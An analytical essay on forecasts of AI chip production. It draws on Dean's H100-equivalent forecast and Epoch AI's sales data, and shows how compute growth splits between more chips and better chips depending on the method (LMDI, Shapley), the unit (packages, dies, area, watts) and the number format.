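For 2026, Dean forecast production of 25 million H100e and a year-end stock of 40 million. Full-year figures don't exist yet, but growth has probably stayed ahead of this forecast. Production will reach about 35 million if it grows 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's trend for quarterly sales since 2024. The stock will reach about 52 million if it grows 2.6-fold, the rate Epoch AI reported for total capacity in November. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, as much as Dean estimated for the entire industry in 2023.

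The mix of growth in 2026 looks less like the forecast. Dean forecast that average performance per unit of area would rise to 1.64 times the H100's, but Blackwell reaches only about 1.26 times in Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July. Until then, Nvidia's average could hardly have risen above Blackwell's level, so nearly all of its growth in computing power had to come from more chip area. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth in total sales has slowed since 2024, though they are not statistically significant, and suggests a lull between chip generations as one possible explanation. A 1.35-fold trend can hold on average over several years even if growth in most single years differs from it.

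### Assumptions behind the two rates

Dean used Nvidia's leading chips to represent the average AI chip, arguing that Nvidia makes most of the total and that its rivals depend on the same progress at TSMC. This works as long as the average chip trails the leading one by the same proportion over time, as it does in the forecast. The average is 0.9 when the H100 is standard. In 2027 it is 2.2, before the allowance for AI design, against 2.5 for Rubin.

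That requires Rubin to take over quickly. If half of the die area produced in 2027 is Rubin and half is Blackwell, average performance per unit of area will be about 1.9 times the H100's. With 25 million H100-sized dies, production would then be 47 million H100e, not 60 million. Judging by the record so far, area might grow fast enough to make up the difference, in which case the total would be right even though both factors were wrong.

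Adding up area also treats a square millimeter of N5 silicon as interchangeable with one of N3. Their prices differ, with Epoch AI's central estimates at $17,500 for an N5 wafer and $20,000 for an N3 wafer. TSMC also makes them on different production lines and has to convert a line to switch it from one node to the other.

AI chips used a little under 400,000 wafers in 2025, or about 10% of N5 and N3 output combined. If all of those chips had been made on N3, they would have taken more than a quarter of that node's output. Rubin moves Nvidia's main product to N3, where Apple alone probably uses more wafers than all four AI chip designers together. Dean's comparison with the combined output of both nodes therefore understates how scarce wafers are for the newest chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that advanced wafers will become a more serious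 limit over the next few years, partly because of the move to N3.

Wafer supply has grown faster than Dean assumed, which has the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that world output of N5 and N3 wafers rose from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. That is an increase of over 50%, while Dean expected about 15% a year from new capacity. Not all of this growth can continue. Some of it may have come from bringing idle lines into use, which can happen only once. Some may not be real output, because Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by a fixed price per wafer and would count a price increase as additional wafers.

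Finally, the split depends on which factor includes the effect of harder manufacturing. Dean subtracts it from production. But packaging and memory get harder to make because designers want better chips, so one could equally subtract it from the gains in performance per unit of area. Area would then grow 2-fold a year and performance per unit of area 1.35 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.13-fold. The total is still 2.25-fold, but area's share of the logarithmic growth rises from 63% to 85%. The data can't settle which version is correct, because Dean's measures how much silicon the factories produce, while the alternative measures the gain from better chips after allowing for the output that manufacturers give up to make them.

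The discount is hard to find in the 2025 figures. CoWoS capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the value of the HBM market rose from $18 billion to $35 billion. Both increases are close to the doubling that Dean assumed before applying the discount, and the die area Nvidia sold also nearly doubled. One reason is that the four US designers raised their share of the HBM market from about 66% to 90%, partly because export controls had shut out Chinese buyers. This let them put more memory in each chip and still make many more chips. Because they already have 90% of the market, they can't increase their share by that much again.

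### Slower growth after 2027

Dean's published figures stop just as wafers are expected to start limiting growth. *Compute Forecast* (2026), a supplement to the Europe 2031 scenario, continues to 2031. It draws on newer work by the AI Futures Project and measures AI computing capacity by the electric power that data centers can use, in gigawatts (GW).

In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the world would reach 435 GW by 2030. Its newer estimate, prepared for a forthcoming scenario called AI 2030, is 300 GW, according to an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast. That is almost a third lower, but the difference in annual growth is modest. Capacity was about 30 GW at the start of 2026, so if both estimates are for the end of 2030, reaching 435 GW requires 1.7-fold growth a year and reaching 300 GW requires 1.6-fold.

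Europe 2031 then fitted a logistic curve, which rises quickly and gradually levels off, to extend the newer estimate to 373 GW in 2031. On this path, annual growth slows from 3.4-fold in the past to around 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.25-fold by 2031.

Europe 2031's rate of 1.25 applies to the total capacity in use, measured by its power, while Dean's rate of 1.25 for the years after 2027 applies to the die area produced in a year.

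Computing power also grows faster than electricity use, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Dean estimates that an H100 in a data center needs 1,000 watts at peak, while a Rubin chip needs about 3,300 watts and has six times the computing power. That is a 1.8-fold gain in computing power per watt over three years, or about 1.2-fold a year. If that rate continued for five years, the 12-fold increase in gigawatts would bring a roughly 30-fold increase in H100e.

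The unit also affects comparisons between countries. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 11.5% in gigawatts but around 5% in H100e, which implies that China's chips use about two and a half times as much power as other countries' chips for the same computing.

Forecasts in gigawatts are hard to compare because forecasters allow different amounts for cooling, networking and other equipment. Epoch AI starts from each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously, which is 700 watts for an H100. Epoch AI says a whole data center typically draws about twice as much as its chips, which would make 1,400 watts per H100. Dean's figure is 1,000 watts, which helps explain why Dean forecast only 15 GW for the end of 2025, half of Europe 2031's figure, even though Dean's forecast for H100e was only about 10% too low.

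Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to EUV lithography. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and they are the most complex equipment in a leading fab. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 of them will exist by 2031, building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. If they were used only for AI chips from 2026 on, they could in theory produce 780 to 870 GW of AI chips.

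The forecast requires about 340 GW of new capacity on top of the 30 GW that already existed, or around 40% of what the machines could make. AI chips would therefore have to use a much larger share of the world's chipmaking equipment than they did in 2025, leaving less for phones, computers and other products. Using all of the equipment for AI chips would add at most about two and a half times as much new capacity as the forecast requires, and shortages of packaging or memory would reduce that amount.

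## How measured growth divides between more chips and better chips

Suppose factories make 1 million AI chips in one year, each with 1 unit of computing power. The next year they make 1.2 million of the same chips and 0.8 million of a new model with 2.5 units each. Total computing power rises from 1 million units to 3.2 million. The number of chips has doubled, and the average chip is 1.6 times as powerful.

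Average performance per chip rose between the two years only because a faster model took 40% of sales. The old chip is as fast as before. Real chip sales data work the same way, because they give each model one fixed rating. Any gain in performance per chip in such data comes from a change in the mix of models sold. A new generation of chips can cause that change, but so can an export ban that takes a weak model off the market, and we can't tell which happened from the average alone.

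### Sharing out the interaction

In absolute terms, output in the example rose by 2.2 million. Adding a million chips of the old average power would have raised it by 1.0 million. Raising the average power of the original million chips to 1.6 would have added 0.6 million. The remaining 0.6 million is an interaction that requires both changes, since it comes from the additional million chips being more powerful than the old ones.

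The interaction is easy to count twice. Without the extra chips, output in the second year would have been 1.6 million lower, which is 73% of the increase. Without the improvement in the average chip, it would have been 1.2 million lower, which is 55%. Each figure is a reasonable measure of one factor's effect, but they add up to more than 100% of the growth because both include the interaction.

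Logarithms leave no remainder to share out, and here they divide the growth about 60 to 40. The logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI), a method common in studies of energy use, converts these shares back into units of output:

*contribution of a factor = L × ln(growth of the factor)*

*L = (new output − old output) ÷ ln(new output ÷ old output)*

*L* is a kind of average of output in the two years. Here it is 2.2 million ÷ 1.16, or about 1.89 million, so the number of chips accounts for 1.31 million of the increase and average power for 0.89 million.

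The Shapley method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. It changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. The number of chips adds 1.0 million if it changes first and 1.6 million if it changes second, when the average chip is already stronger, so its share is the average, 1.3 million.

| Method | From more chips (millions) | From a better average chip (millions) | Chips' share |
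|---|---|---|---|
| Number changes first | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |
| Power changes first | 1.6 | 0.6 | 73% |
| Shapley | 1.3 | 0.9 | 59% |
| LMDI | 1.31 | 0.89 | 60% |

Each of the last two methods implies an assumption about how the factors grew between the two years. LMDI gives the exact answer if each factor grew at a constant percentage rate. With two factors, Shapley gives the exact answer if each grew linearly. The results are close here, but they differ more when one factor grows much more than the other. If the number of chips rose tenfold and average power twofold, the number of chips would account for 77% of the increase under LMDI and 71% under Shapley.

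With either method, the split also depends on the length of the steps. Suppose the number of chips doubles in one year and average power doubles in the next, so the total rises from 1 to 2 and then to 4. Applied to both years at once, either method splits the increase equally. Applied year by year, it attributes the first rise to the number of chips and the second, which is twice as large, to average power, so average power gets two thirds. Shares of logarithmic growth are 50% each in both cases, which is a good reason to use them for a series of several years.

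LMDI also has a problem with new products. If we apply it to each chip model separately, a new model starts from zero, and the method treats its entire output as a change in the sales mix. The number of chips then accounts for only 0.76 million of the 2.2 million, or 35%, although the same data gave 60% before. Shapley still gives 59% if we treat the whole sales mix as one factor. AI chips often go from nothing to most of a company's sales in about a year, so it is safer to apply LMDI to totals. The percentages below are shares of logarithmic growth in totals.

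### Leading systems and training runs

For leading AI supercomputers, the best evidence comes from Pilz and colleagues. They fitted exponential trends to data on the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, between the start of 2019 and March 2025. The number of chips and performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.5 to 1.8 for the number of chips and 1.5 to 1.7 for performance per chip. Total performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 2.7. Pairing the high end of one factor's interval with the low end of the other's puts the number of chips' share of the growth between 43% and 59%.

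The even split between more chips and better chips is more robust than the growth rate. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000. Colossus had 7 times as many chips and over 50 times the performance, so each of its chips was seven or eight times as fast. Performance grew only about 1.9-fold a year between the two systems, because Summit was unusually large for its time, but more chips and better chips still contributed about equally.

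Performance per chip grew faster in these systems than among AI chips in general, where the 16-bit speed of new releases rose 1.38-fold a year (1.28 to 1.48). Pilz and colleagues think this is because leading systems mostly use leading chips. Epoch AI gives a higher rate for chips in general, about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, but that figure probably includes gains from less precise number formats.

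Training compute also depends on how long a run lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4 times per year since 2020 (1.3 to 1.5), and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It attributes 40% of that growth to larger numbers of chips when it looks at the ten largest models at any time, or 48% when it looks at the five largest. For the ten largest, that leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips.

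That split leaves out utilization, which may have grown about 1.1-fold a year. Only 22 models had usable estimates, and the interval of 1.0 to 1.2 is consistent with no growth. At the central estimate, utilization would account for 7% of the growth in computing power.

Longer training runs use the same chips for more time, so they don't add to compute production. Excluding them, more chips account for about 60% of the remaining growth. Growth from longer runs may end soon. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and projects that runs for leading models will reach that length around 2027. Developers would then have to accept slower growth or put more chips into each run.

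None of these rates measures world production, because companies can add computing power by taking a larger share of existing chips. The supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues' data also hold only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, while world sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the largest site's computing power would grow by about 30% a year relative to world sales.

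A single company's computing power can also grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the electric power of its data centers in 2025 and roughly quadrupled its computing power, in a year when the world's total computing power tripled. About four fifths of OpenAI's growth therefore came from more power capacity and the rest from more efficient hardware.

### World chip sales

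Epoch AI's worldwide estimate covering the longest period is growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI labels this as growth in total available computing capacity, but it fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter, so the rate describes sales rather than the installed stock. It is higher than the rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 because it includes the surge of 2023.

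The interval reflects only how far the quarterly points scatter around the trend. It doesn't include the uncertainty in each quarter's estimate, such as a wrong chip price. The data also include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because it put these companies at less than 10% of production at that point. But its January 2026 estimates give them about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, or 13% without Amazon, whose sales figures it later revised down. If they had also held a 25% share in 2022 and 2023, the true trend would be closer to 3.0-fold than 3.3-fold.

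The same estimates allow a count split by year for Nvidia and Google, which supplied over three quarters of the AI computing power sold in 2024. In the table below, Nvidia's figures for the last quarter of 2025 come from dividing Epoch AI's estimates of spending on each chip by the chip's price. The data lack January 2022, so the table uses the rate of the next two months for that month.

| Period | Chips | Performance per chip | Computing power | Chips' share of growth |
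|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 to 2023 | 1.5× | 2.4× | 3.8× | 32% |
| Nvidia, 2023 to 2024 | 3.0× | 1.02× | 3.0× | 98% |
| Nvidia, 2024 to 2025 | 1.2× | 2.3× | 2.7× | 15% |
| Google, 2023 to 2024 | 2.2× | 1.8× | 3.8× | 58% |
| Google, 2024 to 2025 (first three quarters) | 1.3× | 3.2× | 4.2× | 19% |

The total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew by a similar factor each year, but the split between more chips and better chips changed greatly. In 2024, H100s replaced the last A100s, which should have raised average performance per chip, but sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, almost cancelled the gain. If chips made for China are excluded from both years, the number of chips grew 2.7-fold and performance per chip grew 1.26-fold, so the share of growth due to more chips falls from 98% to 81%.

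In 2025 most customers moved to Blackwell, which is about 2.5 times as powerful as the H100, and Nvidia sold only 16% more chips than in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's main chips have ranges of roughly 15–20% in either direction, so the number of chips may not have risen at all. Part of the gain per chip comes from Blackwell's second die, so when growth is split by chip area instead of chip count, area accounts for about 65% of Nvidia's growth that year.

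Over the full three years, Nvidia's annual chip sales grew 5.3-fold and performance per chip grew 5.8-fold. That is 1.7-fold and 1.8-fold a year, so more chips and better chips contributed almost equally to growth.

Growth in the computing power Nvidia sold slowed after 2023 because both the number of chips and the performance per chip grew more slowly. In the fourth quarter of 2023, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips as in the same quarter of 2022, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful, for 5.8 times the computing power. Over the next two years, the number of chips sold in the fourth quarter and their average performance each grew about 1.6-fold a year, for 2.6 times the computing power annually.

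The result for those two years is nearly identical to Pilz and colleagues' result for leading supercomputers, but this is partly luck, because the split depends on the starting quarter. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than a year earlier but 2.4 times as much computing power, so all of that growth came from better chips.

The split for Google's chips also depends on the period chosen. In the third quarter of 2026, TPU shipments rose 65% from the previous quarter and their total computing power doubled, so the number of chips accounted for 72% of the growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts that quarter's shipments at about 800,000 chips, hardly more than Epoch AI's estimate of 780,000 for the third quarter of 2025, yet computing power had risen 2.5-fold over the year. In between, Google had moved to larger and more powerful TPUs, and shipments had fallen below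 500,000 a quarter before recovering.

Extrapolating any one of these splits would produce a badly wrong forecast, because the number of chips tends to rise while a generation is in full production, and performance per chip jumps when buyers move to the next one. A useful split has to cover at least one full generation of chips, preferably more, but the available record of world sales covers only about two.

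Shifts in market share between companies also affect average performance per chip. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, with Nvidia supplying about half of the chips and two thirds of the computing power. The average Nvidia chip was therefore about twice as powerful as the average chip from the other four. If Nvidia had lost sales to them while total computing power stayed the same, the number of chips would have risen and average performance per chip would have fallen, without any change in technology.

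Splitting growth between the number of chips and performance per chip would be less reliable for all companies together, because the chip count can be inaccurate even when the total in H100e is fairly accurate. For 2024, Epoch AI can only place Amazon's production of its older chips between 200,000 and 1 million. The difference of 800,000 is about a tenth of all the AI chips sold that year, but only about 3% of the computing power.

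### How Epoch AI estimates the number of chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from the revenue the company reports each quarter for data center computing, which excludes most networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this revenue is from hardware, splits that hardware revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For example, Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, which is about 300,000 chips at $37,000 each. Epoch AI then spreads the results over calendar quarters, because Nvidia's financial quarters end a month later.

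Epoch AI calculates total computing power from those chip counts, multiplying the number of chips of each model by the model's rating, so an error in price affects both the number of chips and total computing power. If every price were 10% too high in every year, Epoch AI would undercount both by about 10%, but its figures for growth and the split would be correct.

An error distorts the split when it affects some chip models or years more than others. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, while Nvidia disclosed 3 million. The model's count may be low because it assumes too high a price for Blackwell. Raising all the Blackwell counts by 18% to match increases the 2024-to-2025 growth in Nvidia's chip sales from 1.16-fold to 1.30-fold, and the growth in computing power from 2.7-fold to 3.0-fold. Performance per chip also rises slightly, because Blackwell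 has more weight in the average. The number of chips then accounts for 24% of the growth in computing power instead of 15%.

Another possibility is that Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to the previous generation, since its count of those chips is a little higher than Nvidia's. This error would overstate the number of chips and understate their average performance. Shifting $5 billion of 2025 revenue from H100s to Blackwell removes about 190,000 H100s and adds 135,000 Blackwell chips, so the number of chips falls by almost 60,000 but total computing power rises by about 150,000 H100e.

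The Chinese designer Cambricon is one of the few companies to publish unit figures, so its results show how large a price error can be. Its AI chip revenue grew 5.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, but unit sales of its main chip grew only 4.4-fold, from about 25,000 to 110,000. The average price rose 26%. Dividing the 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would give 139,000 chips and overstate computing power by the same 26%.

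For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI has to estimate both the revenue and the price. It estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google, and bases the price on what each TPU costs to make plus Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at 50–65% of the price. A TPU that costs $1,000 to make would sell for between $2,000 and about $2,860, so the number of chips implied by the same revenue varies by over 40%. An error in the margin changes the counts of all TPU models by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect performance per chip.

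A wrong guess about which TPU models Google bought affects estimated performance per chip more than the estimated number of chips. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, new advice from experts led the organization to assume that Google switched to new models sooner. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated total computing power by 36%, so estimated performance per chip rose by 29%.

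Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon changed even more. Epoch first inferred from satellite images of data centers and other evidence that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, the company's main AI chip of 2025. In March 2026 it cut the estimate to the 1.4 million that Amazon had disclosed. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts, whose estimates of 2024 shipments of the company's main AI chip range from 200,000 to 450,000.

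An older Epoch AI series provides a partial check on the Nvidia figures. Epoch started from the same company revenue, but inferred the mix of chip models from a list of known data centers and assumed that each model's price falls by 30% a year. In this series, Nvidia's installed stock grew 2.3-fold (2.2 to 2.5) a year from 2019 to 2024 and reached about 3.9 million H100e at the end of 2024.

The newer data give a stock of about 3.8 million H100e, almost the same as the older series. This figure takes the stock before 2022 from the older series and uses that series' assumption of three months between sale and first use. The two differ much more on the timing of growth. In 2023 the stock grew 1.7-fold in the older series but about 2.3-fold in the newer data.

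Epoch AI also tested how much the price assumption matters in the older series. With assumed price declines of 10% to 40% a year, growth stays between 2.3-fold and 2.4-fold, but the estimated stock ranges from about 3 million to 5 million H100e. Growth over several years is therefore much better established than the size of the stock or the growth in a single year.

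## How the choice of unit changes the answer

The number of chips accounts for 15% of the growth in the computing power that Nvidia sold in 2025, but chip area accounts for about 65%, mainly because each Blackwell chip has two dies.

Changing the definition of a chip shifts growth between "more chips" and "better chips" without changing total growth. The total can also change if an operation is defined differently.

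### Packages, dies, area and watts

Forecasters can measure AI hardware in packages, dies, die area or the watts that the chips need. In each case, computing power equals the number of units times the FLOP/s per unit.

Dean's forecast of 2.25-fold growth a year measures the quantity of chips by area, but its figures also allow a split by package. Over three years, the standard chip changes from the H100 to Rubin, which Dean projected to be six times as fast. Performance per package therefore grows 1.82-fold a year, which leaves only 1.24-fold annual growth in the number of packages (2.25 ÷ 1.82).

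The table repeats this calculation for all four units. The row for dies assumes that Rubin has two, like Blackwell, and the row for watts uses Dean's estimates of how much power each chip needs in a data center.

| Unit | Gain per unit, H100 to Rubin | Gain per unit, per year | Growth in number of units, per year | Quantity's share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 6× | 1.82× | 1.24× | 26% |
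| Die | 3× | 1.44× | 1.56× | 55% |
| Area | 2.5× | 1.36× | 1.66× | 62% |
| Watt | 1.8× | 1.22× | 1.84× | 75% |

The total is 2.25-fold in every row. (Area's share was 63% when calculated from Dean's rounded rates.) A Rubin package outperforms an H100 partly because it contains 2.4 times as much silicon and draws 3.3 times as much power. If we count packages, the whole improvement looks like better chips. If we count area, the extra silicon counts as quantity instead, and if we count watts, the extra power does.

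This recount uses the leading chip to represent the average one. That was reasonable for Nvidia's recent past, since the performance of its average chip grew about 1.8-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, but it may not be reasonable for 2027. If half of the packages sold that year are Rubins and half are Blackwells, the average package would be 4.25 times as fast as an H100, not six times. With the same total, the number of packages would then account for 41% of the growth instead of 26%. Area's share would also rise, from 62% to 73%, so the choice of unit would still matter a lot.

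The switch to Blackwell is a simpler test because it involves only two chips. Dean gives the B200 2.5 times the speed of the H100. Suppose Nvidia had replaced the H100 with the B200, which has two dies per package instead of one, and doubled its output of dies. It would have sold the same number of packages as before and 2.5 times as much computing power. Quantity would account for none of the growth if we count packages, and for 76% if we count dies.

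Dies or die area are the better unit for questions about factories, because a two-die package takes up about twice as much of a wafer as a one-die package. The number of packages matters more to someone who has to install and connect them.

Counting dies works only when the dies are similar in size. Cerebras, a US company, makes the Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip that takes up most of a wafer. The largest square that fits on a 300 mm wafer has an area of 45,000 square millimeters, about that of 55 H100 dies. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists the Wafer-Scale Engine among the few designs that have achieved real deployment, and OpenAI now uses Cerebras chips to run models.

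Suppose factories make a million H100s a year and then switch a tenth of that silicon to wafer-scale chips with the same performance per unit of area. The number of chips falls by almost 10%, average performance per chip rises by about 11%, and total computing power doesn't change. Counting dies gives the same misleading result as counting packages. Only the split by area shows no change in either the amount of silicon or its performance.

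Even area isn't a neutral unit. Wafer-scale chips have memory built into the same silicon as their processors, while GPUs rely mainly on HBM, which sits on separate dies that the area split leaves out. A wafer-scale chip can have fewer FLOP/s per square millimeter than a GPU only because some of its area is used for memory.

### Gigawatts times FLOP per watt

The watt split is useful because power is often the best-known fact about a data center. Companies announce their projects in gigawatts, and a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run.

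Epoch AI used this split to estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how it converts OpenAI's annual power figures to computing power using the specifications and sales mix of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts and keeps them for several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year have the same mix as Nvidia's sales that year.

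The gain per watt in this estimate is based on Nvidia's average customer, not on OpenAI's own data centers. If OpenAI received new chips earlier than other buyers, its computing power grew faster than estimated, and better chips accounted for a larger share of the growth.

Dean also forecasts that, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2027, the power needed per H100e will fall from 1,000 to 550 watts, while total power for the world's stock will rise from 9 to 62 GW. The stock measured in H100e grows almost 12-fold and the power 7-fold, so power accounts for 78% of the logarithmic growth. This is close to the 75% in the table above, although that figure comes from comparing two chips, not from the whole stock.

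Watts are a poor measure of computing power when some chips are much less efficient than others. *Europe 2031* puts China's share of world capacity at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100 equivalents. The shares differ because US export controls keep Chinese designers from using the most advanced process nodes, and transistors made on older nodes need more energy for each operation.

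In a world with 100 GW of AI data centers, China has 11.5 GW and other countries have 88.5 GW. If one gigawatt runs 400,000 H100e in China and a million elsewhere, China has 4.6 million H100e and other countries have 88.5 million, so China has 5% of the total H100e.

Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of global AI computing power, measured in gigawatts, will rise to around 15% by 2031. Measured in H100e, its share will be about 7% if Chinese chips stay as far behind in efficiency as they are now, and around 15% if they catch up.

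Europe 2031 still uses gigawatts, partly because governments have to plan power plants and grids, and partly because its main comparison is between Europe and the United States, which use the same chips.

Newer data from Epoch AI put about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 in China, including chips that China makes itself. These data track where chips end up, while the 5% comes from data on who owns them, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't come from the unit.

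### What counts as an operation

A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, because they need smaller circuits to multiply and less memory to store. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Neural networks tolerate the resulting rounding fairly well, especially if each small block of numbers has its own scale factor.

Manufacturers can also raise a chip's rating by assuming sparsity, which means that many of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are zero. Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications in a model if two of every four weights are zero. In its specification sheets, Nvidia often counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the rating. Most models don't have this pattern of zeros, so forecasters normally use the rating without sparsity.

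The table below compares the H100 with the GB200, the version of Blackwell that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. One PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| How the ratings are chosen | H100 (PFLOP/s) | GB200 (PFLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit for both | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5× |
| 8-bit for both | 2 | 5 | 2.5× |
| Fastest format of each chip | 2 (8-bit) | 10 (4-bit) | 5× |
| 16-bit for the H100, 4-bit for the GB200 | 1 | 10 | 10× |
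| The same, with sparsity for the GB200 only | 1 | 20 | 20× |

In the last row, faster hardware at a constant number format accounts for only a factor of 2.5. Shorter number formats account for a factor of 4, and sparsity accounts for the remaining factor of 2.

If the number of packages doubles during the switch to the GB200, total computing power measured in 16-bit operations grows 5-fold, and the increase in packages accounts for 43% of the growth. If we rate each chip in its fastest format, the total grows 10-fold and that share falls to 30%. The chips are the same in both calculations, but in the second, the change of format appears as a gain in chip quality.

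Developers who can use the new format do get that gain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's Blackwell chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The estimate assumes 4-bit weights but 8-bit operations for attention, the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones, so even this model doesn't get the full benefit of the 4-bit rating. The gain also can't continue for long, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more.

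Total processing performance, the measure behind Dean's H100e, adjusts for number format by multiplying speed by the number of bits. The GB200 scores 40,000 in both 16-bit and 4-bit, so it counts as about 2.5 H100e in either format.

This works only if halving the number of bits exactly doubles the speed. In the GB300, the next version of Blackwell, Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed from 10 to 15 PFLOP/s but left the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds unchanged. The GB300 therefore scores 60,000 (3.8 H100e) in 4-bit and 40,000 (2.5 H100e) in 16-bit.

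According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 racks of GB300s by the end of 2025. Together they have 22% more 4-bit computing power than the same number of GB200 racks would have, but no more 8-bit computing power.

The gap is wider for Rubin. The hardware news site Wccftech gives Rubin's 4-bit speed as 50 PFLOP/s, which is 25 times the H100's 8-bit speed, while Dean projected a 6-fold gain in 16-bit speed.

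Total computing power and performance per package have to be measured in the same format. The 25-fold gain means that performance per package grows 2.9-fold a year. Combining that with Dean's total, which grows 2.25-fold a year but is measured in a different format, would wrongly imply that the number of packages falls by 23% a year.

### Peak speed and useful work

Even at a fixed format, peak FLOP/s doesn't measure how much work a chip can do. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again, so the limit is often memory bandwidth (how fast they can read data) rather than arithmetic.

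Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A rack of GB200s can read 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack can serve many users in the same pass, which reduces the reading time per user. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation for requests of 8,000 tokens, memory bandwidth is the limit until about 870 users share a rack, after which computing speed is.

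Real systems fall well short of both peaks. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the systems achieved about 65% of peak computing speed and 30% of peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data with each other.

After these corrections, the world's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens but only 500 million for prompts of 128,000, although their peak FLOP/s is the same in both cases. For work that depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the GB300's extra 4-bit speed helps little, because the GB300 reads memory no faster than the GB200. But it has about 50% more memory, which leaves room for more users or longer prompts.

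Dean also treats the two kinds of work separately. The production forecast uses total processing performance, which suits training best, but the part about running AI research agents uses memory bandwidth.

#### Growth in memory bandwidth

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. It calculates the total by multiplying the estimated shipments of each chip by the bandwidth on the manufacturer's data sheet. Its sales data combine the H100 and the H200, which do arithmetic equally fast, but the H200 has 76% more memory and reads it about 1.4 times as fast. Epoch AI therefore used six public data points to estimate how quickly buyers moved from the H100 to the H200.

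*Is a compute crunch coming?* gives annual growth rates of 4.1-fold for bandwidth and 3.4-fold for computing power. But bandwidth per chip has not generally grown faster than computing speed. From the A100 to the GB200, bandwidth rose about 4-fold, from 2 to 8 TB/s, while 8-bit speed rose about 8-fold.

The discrepancy may arise because a running total that begins in 2022 at first grows faster than sales. If so, the 4.1-fold rate doesn't show that new chips are shifting toward bandwidth.

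Chips can also be counted by memory. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could make. They chose HBM because it limits production. A GB300 counts as about 3.6 H100s by memory capacity but only 2.5 by 8-bit speed, so the same shipments equal more H100s when measured by memory than by computing power.

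#### Capacity to run agents

Computing speed and bandwidth don't account for the connections between chips, which matter when one model runs on many chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, combines all three in an Inference Performance Index. Li applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

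Both figures count the same chips, so they differ only in performance per chip, which grew 1.8 times as much by the index as by FLOP/s. If the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, for example, that increase would account for 49% of the growth in computing power but only 31% of the growth in capacity to run agents.

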